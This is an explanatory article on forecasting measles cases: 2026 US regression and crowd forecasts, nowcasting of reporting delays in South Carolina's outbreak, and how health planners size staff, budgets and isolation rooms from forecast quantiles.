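Clusters of unvaccinated people are one likely reason for the difference. About 97 percent of US cases in 2026 were in people who were unvaccinated or whose vaccination status was unknown, according to Xinhua's *U.S. reports nearly 7,000 measles cases in 2026* (2026). R may be 0.5 in most of a state but 3 in one community, where the formula 1/(1 − R) no longer applies. With R at 3 and k at 0.27, about 65 percent of introductions still die out by chance. The other 35 percent grow until susceptible people become scarce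 or health workers stop the spread. An introduction is therefore likely to lead to either a few cases or a few hundred, and few outbreaks will be close to the average size.

### Four forecasts for 2026

In *Insights on United States cumulative measles cases during the 2026 outbreak*, published on 3 September 2026, Gondim and colleagues fitted four models to US data from 1996 to 2025 to test how well earlier years predicted 2026.

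Three of the four models are count regressions: Poisson, negative binomial and quasi-Poisson, which multiplies the Poisson variance by an estimated factor. They predict the running total of cases, which was 82,751 at the end of 2025. Their predictors are a steady trend and permanent upward steps in 2014, 2019 and 2025. The fourth is an ARIMAX model, an ARIMA model with additional predictors. It predicts the logarithm of each year's count from a trend, the values for the two previous years and one-year increases in 2014 and 2025.

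The table converts their forecasts and published 95 percent limits from running totals into cases in 2026:

| Model | Forecast for 2026 | Published 95% limits |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 91 | −472 to 1,814 |
| Quasi-Poisson | 91 | −95 to 1,814 |
| Negative binomial | 91 | −472 to 1,814 |
| ARIMAX | 398 | 1,814 to 3,158 |

The country had already reported 1,814 cases by 1 May, but the count regressions forecast only 91 for the whole year. This is because their 2025 step applies to a single year of the data, so they fit that year exactly, however many cases it had. Their forecast for 2026 is then the 2025 running total plus the usual trend of 0.11 percent a year.

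Gondim and colleagues raised any forecast or limit below 1,814 to that number, because a full-year total cannot be lower than the count on 1 May. As a result, 1,814 also appears in every interval. If the count regressions' intervals were originally symmetric, their upper limits were about 650 cases for the Poisson and negative binomial models and 280 for the quasi-Poisson model. The observed count was far above both, but after the adjustment it equals the upper limit. The article's statement that the 2026 total fell within every model's 95 percent band is true of the count regressions only because of this adjustment.

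The adjustment raised the ARIMAX lower limit, which would otherwise have been about 50 cases. It did not change the upper limit of about 3,160, and the count on 3 December was more than twice that limit.

Gondim and colleagues scored the unadjusted forecasts by comparing full-year predictions with only four months of cases. The count regressions were 1,723 cases too low and ARIMAX was 1,416 too low, although the count regressions had fitted the earlier data much better. The final errors will be several times larger once the full year's cases are counted.

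They also forecast each year from 2016 to 2025 using only earlier data. The mean absolute error was 441 cases for the count regressions and 497 for ARIMAX, but ARIMAX had the lower root mean squared error (682 against 838). The article does not include a simple baseline. A forecast of 100 cases every year would have had a mean absolute error of about 405, lower than any of the models. Most of that error comes from 2019 and 2025, so the ranking of the models depends heavily on those years.

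The article proposes treating any year with more than about 500 cases as a separate outbreak year. Ordinary years from 1996 to 2024 averaged 111 cases and never exceeded 381, while 2014, 2019 and 2025 all had more than 660. The rule would have identified 2026 as an outbreak year by the end of January, but it does not predict how many more cases to expect. Adding a permanent 2026 step to the count regressions would repeat the earlier mistake, because the regressions would then forecast only about 100 cases for 2027.

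### Why running totals give falsely narrow intervals

Judging error against a running total of cases makes a poor model look accurate. The Poisson model's average error on the data used to fit it was 65 cases, which is less than 0.1% of the running total but more than half the count in an ordinary year.

Using running totals also hides overdispersion. The quasi-Poisson model estimated the variance at 0.11 times the mean, which made the data seem much less variable than counts of independent events. The annual counts from 2018 to 2025, however, have a variance about 1,200 times their mean. Gondim and colleagues recognise that the low estimate results from using running totals, but the published intervals still depend on it.

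Errors in a running total of cases carry forward from year to year. Suppose a model expects 100 cases a year and the counts are 110, 95 and 120. The annual errors are 10, −5 and 20, but the errors in the running total are 10, 5 and 25, because each includes the errors from earlier years. A standard regression on the running total treats its errors as independent and so counts the same information several times.

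Fitting a straight line to the running total of cases can greatly understate the uncertainty in the estimated annual average. Suppose 30 annual counts are independent and have a standard deviation of 50. The standard error of their average is about 9 cases. If an analyst instead estimates the annual average from the slope of the fitted line, the true standard error is about 10, but the usual formula gives about 1.5. A 95 percent confidence interval based on that formula would contain the true average less than a quarter of the time.

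King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2014), in *Avoidable errors in the modeling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, found a similar failure with transmission models. They simulated 500 outbreaks of 39 weeks at each of three levels of reporting noise, then estimated the average number of people one case would infect in a fully susceptible population. When they fitted a model to cumulative counts, its 99 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 25 percent of the time. The estimates were about right on average, and the smooth cumulative curve seemed to fit very well, so an analyst would have had little warning that the intervals were too narrow.

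Their fitted model also left out randomness in transmission, which makes the uncertainty of a forecast grow too slowly as the horizon lengthens. King and colleagues recommend using models with random transmission and fitting them to the counts for each period.

Analysts can still use published running totals if they subtract each total from the next before fitting the model. They can also simulate the errors. For a 2018 outbreak in Israel, Predictive Science's *Measles* describes fitting a polynomial to cumulative cases, drawing new weekly counts at random around the fitted curve, and refitting the curve to each simulated series. This carries the errors forward correctly, but the simulated weekly counts came from a Poisson distribution, so the intervals still left out overdispersion.

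### Crowd forecasts of the 2026 total

Forecasters on Metaculus could use news and judgement as well as past counts. Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook 2025/26* (2025) published their estimates about once a month. The table shows how these changed, along with CIDRAP's simple extrapolation from January:

| Date | Source | Cases so far in 2026 | Forecast for 2026 | 50% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
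| 24 October 2025 | Metaculus | – | 721 | 306 to 1,572 |
| 24 November 2025 | Metaculus | – | 959 | 464 to 2,261 |
| 15 December 2025 | Metaculus | – | 1,396 | 696 to 2,644 |
| 8 January 2026 | Metaculus | not stated | 2,088 | 1,166 to 3,627 |
| 30 January 2026 | CIDRAP | 588 | more than 7,000 | none |
| 27 February 2026 | Metaculus | 1,136 | more than 5,000 | about 3,100 to more than 5,000 |
| 16 March 2026 | Metaculus | 1,281 | 5,326 | 3,925 to 6,884 |
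| 15 May 2026 | Metaculus | 1,842 | 3,498 | 2,850 to 4,445 |

By 3 December, the count had reached 6,943, above all of these 50 percent intervals except February's, which had no upper limit. The forecasts all concern the same total, so the misses are closer to one failure than to six independent ones.

In October, the forecasters expected fewer cases in 2026 than in 2025 because case counts had usually fallen after a year with many cases. There were few recent examples, and one was the fall from 1,274 cases in 2019 to 13 in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Outbreaks can also continue from one year into the next. South Carolina's began in October 2025 and had reached 847 cases by 30 January 2026. Only eight of the country's first 588 cases in 2026 came from outbreaks that had started that year.

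The crowd still gave unexpectedly high case counts a higher probability than the statistical models did. Its October forecast gave an 8 percent chance of more than 5,000 cases, but the report also gives 8 percent for more than 2,000, so one of the two is probably wrong. The ARIMAX model's limits imply a chance of less than 1 percent.

The May forecast was worse than the March one, despite two more months of data. It seemed accurate at first. From 7 May to early August, cases rose by about 48 a week. At that pace, the year would have ended with about 3,500 cases, almost exactly the median forecast. The forecasters had named an autumn rise and a single large outbreak as risks, but they put the chance of more than 10,000 cases below 3 percent.

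CIDRAP's extrapolation was closest to the December count, largely by luck, because cases never occurred at a steady rate. At the late November rate of about 550 a week, the year would end with about 9,000 cases.

Two other crowd forecasts are undated. Metaculus' *How many measles cases will be reported in the United States* (2025) gives a median of 689 and a 50 percent interval from 333 to 1,905. The question opened on 25 June 2025 and forecasts were stable from July to October, so the forecast probably dates from those months. Good Judgment Open's *How many cases of measles in the US will the CDC report* (2026), from another forecasting site, gives a 61 percent chance of 3,500 cases or more. Forecasters there had just ruled out a total below 1,000, which suggests the forecast dates from late February or March 2026.

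### Texas in 2025 and Japan in 2018

Forecasting a single outbreak is easier in one respect, because the virus has already arrived, but the forecast must allow for the outbreak's end. *Forecasting and quantifying the role of vaccination strategies* (2026) used Texas data from 20 January to 27 May 2025 to forecast daily cases until 30 August. It compared Prophet, a Facebook forecasting package that combines a trend with repeating seasonal patterns, with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a neural network for sequences. Prophet was more accurate on standard measures. Both models forecast that measles would persist, with an average of one to two new cases a day (95 percent confidence interval also one to two).

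That interval can describe only the average, because with an average of 1.5 independent cases a day, the daily count would be zero or more than two on about 41 percent of days.

The average was also wrong, since by 18 August the outbreak had gone 42 days without a new case. The forecast assumed no further public health measures, so it was partly a scenario projection. But chance alone can also end an outbreak, a possibility that a branching process includes and an extrapolated average leaves out. For example, if three people are infectious, R is 0.7 and k is 0.27, there is a 35 percent chance that none of them infects anyone.

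A forecast for Japan made better use of the biology of measles. In March 2018, a traveller who had recently been in Thailand flew from Taiwan to Okinawa and started an outbreak of 124 cases. *Real Time Forecasting of Measles Using Generation-dependent Mathematical Model in Japan, 2018* (Akhmetzhanov, Lee and colleagues, 2018) modelled the outbreak as a series of generations. Successive cases in a chain of transmission were 11.7 days apart on average, with a standard deviation of only three days, so the early generations appeared as separate waves. The model estimates how many people each generation infected and corrects for the delay between illness and laboratory confirmation, which averaged 4.5 days.

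They refitted the model to the data available every eight days from 1 April to 25 May. With the last data set, they estimated 123.2 cases in total, excluding the traveller, with a 95 percent interval from 102.1 to 145.4. The actual number was 123. Nearly everyone in the outbreak had already fallen ill by 25 May, which makes the accuracy of this estimate less impressive. The interval is about as wide as a Poisson distribution alone would give for a count of 123.

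Earlier forecasts had a more serious limitation. The best-fitting model had two generations before 9 April, three after that and four from 25 April. It could not forecast a new generation until some of that generation's cases had appeared, unless the forecasters assumed how many people the latest cases would infect. Akhmetzhanov and colleagues therefore describe the forecasts as a minimum for future cases. They also note that the model leaves out chance in transmission and the number of susceptible people among those exposed. A health department most needs to know whether the outbreak will continue, but an interval around this minimum does not account for further generations of cases.

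### Heavier tails, vaccination data and scenarios

A heavy-tailed distribution gives more probability to extreme outcomes. The ARIMAX model's published upper limit implies a chance of about one in 300 of at least 6,943 cases in 2026. Replacing the normal distribution on the log scale with a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, while keeping the same centre and scale, would raise that chance to about one in 27. The 95 percent interval would then run from about 13 to 11,500 cases. That range includes the December count and every US annual total since 2018, so it would give planners little help. Choosing how heavy the tail should be is also difficult, as the calculations for the Disneyland outbreak show.

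Vaccination data are more useful for predicting where an outbreak could grow than when one will start. In *Forecasted Size of Measles Outbreaks Associated With Vaccination Exemptions for Schoolchildren*, Sinclair, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) simulated 1,000 outbreaks in each metropolitan area of Texas at 2018 vaccination rates. In Austin and Dallas, one introduction in 20 led to more than 400 cases. Even at R = 0.95, the simple branching process puts the chance of an outbreak that large at only about one in 100. The simulations showed a substantial risk of such outbreaks in Texas six years before the state had one, although it occurred in a rural county.

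Local vaccination coverage did show a risk in Gaines County. According to *Modeling the Impact of MMR Vaccination Strategies on Measles Outbreaks in Texas*, kindergarten coverage there fell from 92.6 percent in 2013–2014 to 82.0 percent in 2024–2025. If the remaining 18 percent had no immunity, each case would infect two or three others among children who mixed only with each other. National kindergarten coverage is much less useful for forecasting the next year's cases. It fell by only a tenth of a percentage point between 2024–2025 and 2025–2026, while annual cases tripled.

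The same study estimated 13 cases per 1,000 residents in Brazos County, with a 95 percent interval from 12 to 14. The county has more than 230,000 residents, so this rate would mean about 3,000 cases, four times as many as in the West Texas outbreak. The estimate makes sense only as a scenario in which the virus spreads widely there, and the narrow interval doesn't include the uncertainty about whether it will.

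CIDRAP's *2025 measles resurgence carries estimated $244 million price tag* describes a scenario in which vaccination coverage among children up to age six falls by one percentage point a year for five years. The projection for 2030 is 17,232 US measles cases, with a 50 percent interval from 9,177 to 26,428.

During an outbreak, the assumptions behind a projection can change within weeks. *Challenges and Opportunities in Disease Forecasting in Outbreak Settings* describes measles forecasts made in early 2015 for Lola prefecture in Guinea, where the Ebola epidemic had disrupted health services. Researchers estimated that 24 to 43 percent of children aged one to five were susceptible, and first projected an outbreak of about ten weeks that would infect 40 children per 1,000. Health workers then substantially revised the case reports, and a second forecast was lower but still predicted a significant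 outbreak. Cases quickly fell, but a vaccination campaign took place at the same time, so the outcome can't fairly be used to judge the second forecast.

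## Correcting recent counts for reporting delays

The case count for a given date routinely keeps rising for days or weeks as late reports arrive. The case reports that health workers revised in Guinea were an extreme example of this problem. A nowcast estimates what the final count will be.

### Why growth can look like decline

Suppose the number of people who develop a rash grows by half every week:

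| Week of rash | Final count | Share reported so far | Count in today's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks ago | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| Three weeks ago | 60 | 95% | 57 |
| Two weeks ago | 90 | 80% | 72 |
| Last week | 135 | 40% | 54 |

Today's data show a fall of a quarter in the last week, when cases actually rose by 50 percent.

Counting cases by report date avoids incomplete counts for the most recent days, but each day's reports then include people who fell ill at different times. When an epidemic is shrinking, late reports of older cases can push a day's count above the number of people who fell ill that day. Estimates of the effective reproduction number, Rt, may then be too high, according to *Improved estimation of the effective reproduction number with heterogeneous transmission rates* (2025).

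Another option is to discard the incomplete days and forecast from the older ones. *An application of nowcasting methods* tested this on norovirus cases in England and found that models using the incomplete days did better, although their performance depended on how consistently laboratories reported.

### Dividing by the share reported so far

The simplest correction uses a record of how earlier counts filled up. *Quantifying, Understanding, and Correcting for Delays in Routine Dengue Case Reporting* gives a hypothetical week with 90 cases in the data one week later, 95 after five weeks and 100 in the end. Reporting was thus 90 percent complete after one week. If 60 percent of measles cases have usually arrived by now, 30 reported cases suggest a final count of

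30 ÷ 0.6 = 50

The true total could still differ from the estimate by chance. If reports arrive independently and nothing else is known about the total, a 95 percent interval runs from about 40 to 63. For the latest day, when perhaps 10 percent of cases have been reported, 3 reports give an estimate of 30 cases, with an interval from about 11 to 84.

Forecasters often arrange the data in a table that *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) calls a reporting triangle. Each row is a day on which people fell ill, and each column is a reporting delay in days. Older rows are complete, but recent rows contain counts for only the shortest delays, so the nowcast estimates the missing counts. The mpox model estimated delays from recent data only, so that they reflected current reporting practice. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* found that ignoring changes in the delay can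 severely bias the nowcast.

Reporting delays estimated during an outbreak look shorter than they are, because recent cases with long delays are not in the data yet. This problem is called right truncation. Suppose half of all cases are reported after 2 days, the other half after 12, and the outbreak doubles every 10 days. On any given day, the slow reports coming in are for cases that began 10 days earlier than the fast ones, when the outbreak was half as large, so slow reports make up only a third of the data. An analyst who doesn't correct for this will estimate that two-thirds of cases are reported within 2 days, and will scale 30 cases reported in that time up to 45 when the correct total is 60. EpiNow2, an R package for nowcasting, has a function that makes this correction.

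### How a renewal model works

Dividing by completeness treats each day separately. A renewal model also uses the fact that today's infections come from earlier ones. In the version that *Model definition* sets out for EpiNow2, the number of new infections on day t is

Iₜ = Rₜ × sum over s of (gₛ × Iₜ₋ₛ)

where gₛ is the probability that one infection follows another by s days. The model then spreads the infections over later days to get the expected number of rashes, multiplies by the share of infections that doctors ever report, and multiplies again by the share of those reports that should have arrived by now. It compares the result with the actual data, using a negative binomial distribution for chance variation.

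Suppose, for simplicity, that a quarter of infections occur 9 days after the infection that caused them, half after 12 days and a quarter after 15. If there were 32, 24 and 20 infections 9, 12 and 15 days before a given day, their weighted sum is 25, and an Rt of 1.2 gives 30 new infections that day. Those people develop a rash about ten days later. If 60 percent of their reports should have arrived by now, the model predicts 18 reports so far. If there are 24, either chance produced the extra six or Rt was higher, and an Rt of 1.6 would account for all of them. The model's estimate of Rt usually falls between 1.2 and 1.6, and it must also fit the counts on neighbouring days. The model therefore estimates the final counts and Rt together.

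The most recent estimate of Rt is still partly an extrapolation. Most people infected in the last ten days have no rash yet, so the data contain little information about current transmission, and the model relies on the assumption that Rt changes gradually.

Many earlier methods first adjusted the counts for cases not yet reported, then estimated Rt from them. *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (Lison, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with a joint model that estimates both together, using simulated outbreaks in which half of the reports took more than a week. Smoothing in the first step could bias the Rt estimates while cases were growing or shrinking exponentially, and the joint model avoided this.

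*A renewal-equation approach to estimating Rt and infectious disease case counts* (Bajaj, Thompson and Lambert, 2025) also estimated the delays, the final counts and Rt in one model, and tested it on the Dutch measles outbreak of 2013–2014, using six dates. Its Rt estimates were always better than those from the raw counts. However, the intervals were too narrow, possibly because reports arrived in bunches, and did not always contain the values calculated later from complete data. Letting the chance of a report vary more did not solve the problem.

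### Twelve nowcasts in South Carolina

South Carolina reported 997 measles cases between October 2025 and March 2026, at the time the most in any US outbreak for about three decades. Pennsylvania's outbreak had passed that total by October 2026, with about 1,300 cases (McPhillips 2026, *One US measles outbreak is proving particularly deadly. Here’s why*). CDC ran a renewal model in EpiNow2 on South Carolina's case list about twice a week. This was the agency's first use of nowcasting during an active measles outbreak. Miller, Routledge and colleagues later compared 12 of these nowcasts with the case list of 17 March, which had rash dates for 986 cases (*Use of Nowcasting to Estimate Real-Time Transmission Trends During a Measles Outbreak*).

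The table shows cumulative cases on each date. The two coverage columns give the share of daily counts in the preceding 14 days that fell inside their intervals. The 50 percent results come from a supplement, *Extended evaluation of nowcast model performance*. The trend label depends on the probability that Rt was above 1: at least 95 percent for "increasing", 60 to 95 percent for "likely increasing", 5 to 40 percent for "likely decreasing" and less than 5 percent for "decreasing".

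| Date of data | Reported so far | Nowcast (90% interval) | Final count | Coverage, 90% intervals | Coverage, 50% intervals | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 December | 146 | 158 (118–215) | 170 | 100% | 57% | Likely increasing |
| 23 December | 153 | 168 (125–226) | 185 | 100% | 71% | Likely increasing |
| 6 January | 223 | 249 (197–319) | 424 | 71% | 50% | Likely increasing |
| 13 January | 383 | 432 (335–558) | 611 | 57% | 14% | Increasing |
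| 16 January | 466 | 545 (430–705) | 701 | 79% | 43% | Increasing |
| 23 January | 633 | 721 (581–911) | 835 | 100% | 64% | Likely increasing |
| 27 January | 722 | 774 (641–943) | 870 | 100% | 79% | Likely decreasing |
| 30 January | 785 | 842 (698–1,018) | 901 | 100% | 93% | Likely decreasing |
| 3 February | 834 | 893 (755–1,068) | 930 | 100% | 93% | Likely decreasing |
| 6 February | 884 | 929 (789–1,100) | 936 | 100% | 86% | Likely decreasing |
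| 10 February | 905 | 939 (803–1,107) | 945 | 100% | 79% | Decreasing |
| 17 February | 936 | 962 (822–1,127) | 970 | 93% | 79% | Likely decreasing |

Ten of the 12 intervals for cumulative cases contained the final count. The intervals from 6 and 13 January missed it by 105 and 53 cases, and the 16 January interval contained it by a margin of only four cases. All 12 central estimates were too low, but each was closer to the final count than the number reported at the time.

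The ten successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because every interval starts below the number of cases already reported. On 17 February, for example, the lower end was 822 when the state had already listed 936. Confirmed cases are seldom removed from a list, so in practice an interval could miss the final count only if its upper end was too low. The lower ends are probably too low because the model simulates the count for every day, including days that are already complete. Lison and colleagues' method for completing the counts simulates only the missing cases and adds them to the known ones, so it can't produce totals below the number already reported.

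The intervals for daily counts were too narrow during rapid growth, in the nowcasts of 6, 13 and 16 January, and too wide in the other nine. The 90 percent intervals covered 69 percent of daily counts in those three nowcasts and 99 percent in the rest, or 92 percent over all 12. The 50 percent intervals covered 36 percent in those three and 78 percent in the rest. The 14-day periods overlap, so these figures come from fewer separate days than it appears from the table.

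Cases peaked on 13 and 14 January, but the model did not indicate a decline until 27 January. People with a rash at the peak had caught measles around 3 or 4 January, so infections had probably been falling for more than three weeks by 27 January. Some of that delay was unavoidable because a fall in infections reduces the number of new rashes only about ten days later. Miller and colleagues judged the trends by eye against the final case counts because nobody can observe the true Rt.

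### Why the January estimates were too low

In the two weeks up to 6 January, 239 people developed a rash, according to the final list. The data available that day included about 61 of them (25.7 percent). Dividing 61 by 0.257 would have given the right answer, but nobody knew that the share reported had fallen so far from about 77 percent in December. The nowcast added only 26 cases to the reported total, roughly what it would have added if 70 percent of recent cases had been reported.

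Miller and colleagues identify several causes. Transmission rose quickly at the end of December, probably because families and congregations gathered for the holidays, and the model had no information about this. The increase also caused a backlog in the state's records. A model that assumes stable delays underestimates recent cases when reports arrive later than usual, so the backlog hid part of the increase.

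CDC also measured only part of the delay. It counted the days from the rash until the state health department learned of the case. The median was 2 to 3 days, and about 93 percent of cases reached the department within 14 days. But a case could enter the model only once it appeared, with a rash date, on the list sent to CDC. The estimated delay therefore left out any backlog after the department learned of the case, which would explain how reporting could seem so fast while three-quarters of recent cases were missing.

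Missing rash dates contributed to the undercount, since CDC excluded cases without one. Lison and colleagues argue against excluding these cases because the share of missing dates can change over time, and *Near real-time surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic with incomplete data* found that nowcasts can be biased when many dates are missing and case numbers change suddenly. However, at most 10 percent of the cases on any South Carolina list lacked a date. On 6 January, that was at most about 25 cases, while the reported count was 201 too low, so most of the missing cases must have been absent from the list.

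CDC also did not correct the delay estimates for right truncation, and this omission would have made the nowcasts too low while cases were rising. The effect was probably modest because most delays were short, though a few were very long. The longest was 70 days, for a rash that began in October, according to the supplement *Delay from measles rash onset to public health report date*.

Contact tracers had identified 362 people, or 36.7 percent of cases, before their rash began. CDC included these cases in its counts but left them out of the delay estimates because their delays were negative. Omitting them makes reporting look slower than it was, which should raise a nowcast, so the omission is unlikely to explain the January errors.

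### Staffing over the holidays

Just before Christmas, the reported counts seemed to be falling, but the December nowcasts indicated that the outbreak was probably growing. Partly because of the nowcasts, the state kept staffing high over the holidays and began hiring more case investigators and contact tracers, according to CDC's *Partnerships*. The cumulative count then rose from 185 to 424 in two weeks.

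The direction of the trend was more useful than the predicted size. A department that had matched its staff to the 249 cases estimated on 6 January would have had far too few people. From late January, the nowcasts gave officials some assurance that the fall in cases was real, and the state scaled back its response in February and March. The nowcasts were one of several sources officials used. Neither account includes an estimate of how many cases the extra staff prevented.

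### Infections that nobody reports

Even a perfect nowcast leaves out a sick child whose parents never call a doctor.

In its risk assessment of 3 March 2026, CDC concluded that there were "likely some undocumented cases" in the affected region, according to Healthbeat's *No new measles cases in South Carolina for a week*. CDC also said that transmission could seem to slow when it had not, because people were avoiding testing and health care. Robin LaCroix, a paediatric infectious disease specialist in the area, described reasons families had to avoid testing and care. Investigators asked patients where they had been for the previous four days, and schools sent exposed unvaccinated classmates home for 21 days. LaCroix believed that the official count captured only a fraction of infections.

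Linda Bell, the state epidemiologist, replied later in March that wastewater tests were not detecting measles and that emergency departments were not seeing more patients with measles-like symptoms. Shastri (2026) reports in *South Carolina's measles outbreak is over after sickening nearly 1,000 people* that the state declared the outbreak over in April, after 42 days without a new linked case. Large hidden chains of infection in March would probably have produced some recognised cases in that time, so the outcome supports Bell. It does not settle how many infections went unreported in January, because chains that had already died out would leave no later cases.

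Where nearly everyone catches measles, researchers can estimate the reporting rate from long records of births and cases, but they cannot do this for a six-month outbreak in a mostly vaccinated state. Estimates of Rt are distorted mainly when the reporting rate changes. If the share of cases reported falls from 50 to 40 percent between one generation of cases and the next, a true Rt of 1.1 looks like 0.88, and a growing outbreak appears to be shrinking.

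### How errors carry into forecasts

A forecast takes both its starting level and its growth rate from the latest counts, so an error in those counts affects both. Suppose a county had 100 cases in one week and 150 the next, and cases keep growing by 50 percent a week. Two weeks later, the weekly count will be about 338. If the data are 90 percent complete for the first week and 60 percent complete for the second, they show 90 cases in both weeks, and a model that uses them without correction forecasts 90.

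A partial correction can still leave a large forecast error. If the analyst assumes last week's data are 75 percent complete, the corrected counts are 100 and 120, and the forecast is about 173. The estimate for last week is 20 percent too low, but the forecast is 49 percent too low.

A forecaster can carry the nowcast's uncertainty into the forecast by starting each simulation from a different draw of the nowcast, with its own recent counts and Rt. Dong and Wakefield similarly draw a new reporting rate for each simulation. The draws still don't account for errors in anything the model treats as known, such as a fixed delay distribution.

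Missing cases also matter when an outbreak seems to be ending. Bajaj and colleagues simulated a fading Ebola epidemic in which no reported case had begun in the last week, then ran 1,000 projections from each of three starting points. With perfect data, 71 percent of the projections had no cases 50 days later. With the raw counts, 86 percent had none, because some people who were already ill were not yet in the data. This happened even though the raw-count projections used the correct Rt. With the researchers' method, which allowed for the missing cases and for uncertainty in Rt, the figure was 67 percent.

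## How planners use measles forecasts

Even an accurate forecast is of little use to a planner if it covers the wrong period, place or quantity. A hospital needs to know how many isolation rooms to prepare for next week, while a state legislature needs to know what measles may cost next year.

### Matching the forecast to the decision

CDC issued training materials on this choice in June 2026. The first lesson, *Applying outbreak analytics to public health response* (2026), tells health departments to start from the question, the stage of the outbreak and the data they have. CDC's *Practical Modeling Concepts for Public Health* matches four kinds of output to different horizons. A qualitative assessment is a quick judgement of how an outbreak might develop, and can be made with hardly any data. Nowcasts cover the present, short-term forecasts cover the coming days and weeks, and scenario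 models compare possible futures months ahead. CDC's *Modeling across different time horizons* gives forecasts a range of one to four weeks, or about two generations of measles cases.

For measles, the main decisions need different forecasts:

| Decision | Time ahead | What to forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Contact tracers and isolation rooms | Days to four weeks | The highest number needed at once |
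| Vaccine supply and campaigns | Weeks to months | Total cases in each place, with and without a campaign |
| Budget | A year | Total cases and the number of outbreaks |

Staffing needs depend on the number of contacts as well as cases. New Mexico had 100 cases between February and September 2025. According to CIDRAP's *New Mexico's 2025 measles outbreak cost $5.4 million*, 133 public health workers spent 22,399 hours on the response and reached 2,946 contacts. That is about 29 contacts and 224 hours per case. At the same rate, a forecast of 10 cases in a week implies 2,240 hours of work, or 56 people working full time for a week. Some of New Mexico's hours probably went to its vaccination campaign, so each extra case may take fewer hours than this.

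The number of isolation rooms in use equals the number of new patients per day multiplied by the length of stay in days. If 28 people a week need a room for five days each, about 20 rooms are full at any time. Planners should therefore ask forecasters for the peak number of rooms in use, which can be calculated from simulated paths, rather than the weekly total of new patients.

Vaccine takes time to arrive. During a 2015 outbreak in Guinea, a large shipment reached the country by the end of March but did not reach the affected prefecture until mid-April. A two-week forecast would have been too short for anyone ordering doses. A forecast of the national total would also have been too coarse, because a vaccination team needs to know which towns to visit.

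CDC's *Activity 1*, an exercise from the same training, concerns staffing at a sports stadium where more than 2,000 people are sheltering from a hurricane. Two of them have measles at first, and five more cases follow within a week and another nine in the next ten days. CDC recommends a short-term forecast for the next three weeks, because the population is well defined and the vaccination rates and biology of measles are known. It advises the department to give the modellers a timeline of cases that preserves revisions and delays, and details such as whether people share sleeping areas.

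The forecast would still have to assume something about vaccination in the stadium. If the manager has not yet decided whether to vaccinate everyone, a scenario model is the better choice.

### Budgets and the cost of outbreaks

US measles outbreaks had cost nearly $83 million in 2026 by early November, according to a Johns Hopkins University tool (Steinzor, 2026, *US Measles Outbreaks Cost Nearly $83 Million in 2026*). The public health response accounted for about $56 million, lost productivity for almost $25 million and medical care for more than $1.8 million. CDC had counted 5,182 cases by 5 November, so the average cost was about $16,000 per case.

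To set a budget, planners need a forecast of the number of outbreaks as well as total cases, because each outbreak has a fixed cost. An earlier study by the same researchers estimated this cost at about $298,000, plus $16,300 for each additional case, excluding productivity losses. On those figures, one outbreak of 100 cases costs about $1.9 million, while the same number of cases spread across 20 outbreaks of five costs about $7.3 million.

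The cost per case is at least as uncertain as the number of cases. The International Vaccine Access Center's *Estimating the Financial Costs of Measles Outbreaks in the United States* (2025) found an average of about $43,000 per case across 18 states, with a range from just under $7,000 to more than $243,000. New Mexico's outbreak cost $53,522 per case. For the United States in 2025, the Johns Hopkins tool gives a total of a little over $37 million, whereas a study led by Yale researchers gives $244 million, or $104,629 per case, as CIDRAP reports. The two estimates cover nearly the same number of cases but differ by a factor of more than six. A budget forecast that multiplies an interval for cases by one fixed cost will therefore greatly understate the uncertainty in total cost.

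### How much to prepare

Suppose a hospital must decide how many isolation rooms to prepare for the busiest day of an outbreak. Each room costs C to prepare, whether or not anyone uses it, and each patient without a room costs the hospital L.

One more room always adds C to the cost. It saves L only if the number of patients turns out to be higher than the number of rooms already prepared, x. The extra room is worth preparing as long as

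L × P(need > x) > C

so the hospital should stop when P(need > x) has fallen to C/L. The best number of rooms is therefore the forecast's quantile at probability 1 − C/L. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, derive the same rule with calculus.

An unused room wastes C. A missing room costs L but saves the C the hospital would have spent on it, so the net cost of a shortage is L − C. If a shortage costs nine times as much as a surplus, then L − C = 9C, so L = 10C. The hospital should then prepare for the 90th percentile of the forecast, because 1 − C/L = 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

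This is where calibration affects patients directly. If the forecast's "90th percentile" is really the 80th, the hospital will run out of rooms in 20 percent of outbreaks instead of 10 percent. The table shows the consequences for an invented case in which the number of rooms needed follows a log-normal distribution with a median of 10. Costs are in multiples of the cost of one unused room:

| Rooms prepared | Chance of a shortage | Average number of rooms short | Average cost |
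|---|---|---|---|
| 22 (true 90th percentile) | 10% | 0.9 | 18.4 |
| 17 (true 80th percentile) | 19% | 1.6 | 20.5 |
| 10 (median) | 50% | 3.8 | 36.2 |

The miscalibrated forecast nearly doubles the chance of a shortage, but raises the average cost by only 11 percent because the hospital also pays for fewer empty rooms. Planning for the median, as many people would if given only a point forecast, nearly doubles the cost. A somewhat overconfident probabilistic forecast can therefore be much better than none.

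Under this rule, no single interval suits every planner. The upper end of a 95 percent interval is normally the 97.5th percentile, which is right only if a shortage costs 39 times as much as a surplus. If the two cost the same, the median is best. Few health departments can state their cost ratio exactly, but a rough estimate is enough to choose between the 80th percentile (a ratio of four) and the 95th (a ratio of 19).

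### Scoring forecasts by the allocations they produce

Planners often have to divide a fixed supply among several places. The total expected unmet need is lowest when every place has the same chance of a shortage. If one county had a 10 percent chance and another had a 30 percent chance, moving a unit of supply from the first to the second would reduce that total.

Gerding and colleagues score a forecast by dividing the supply as the forecast implies, then counting the unmet need that perfect foresight would have avoided. Zero is the best score. In one of their examples, the forecasts for two places are exponential distributions with averages of 1 and 4, and there are 10 units to share. Given these forecasts, the best division is 2 and 8. If the places turn out to need 1 and 10, the second is 2 units short. Perfect foresight would still have left it 1 unit short, so the score is 1.

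A forecast with averages of 2 and 8 would lead to the same division and receive the same score. The allocation score therefore rewards correct proportions between places, even if every forecast is too high. The weighted interval score (WIS) instead evaluates each place separately. It is also linked to decisions because it approximates an average over many stocking problems with different cost ratios, but those ratios may not resemble any real planner's.

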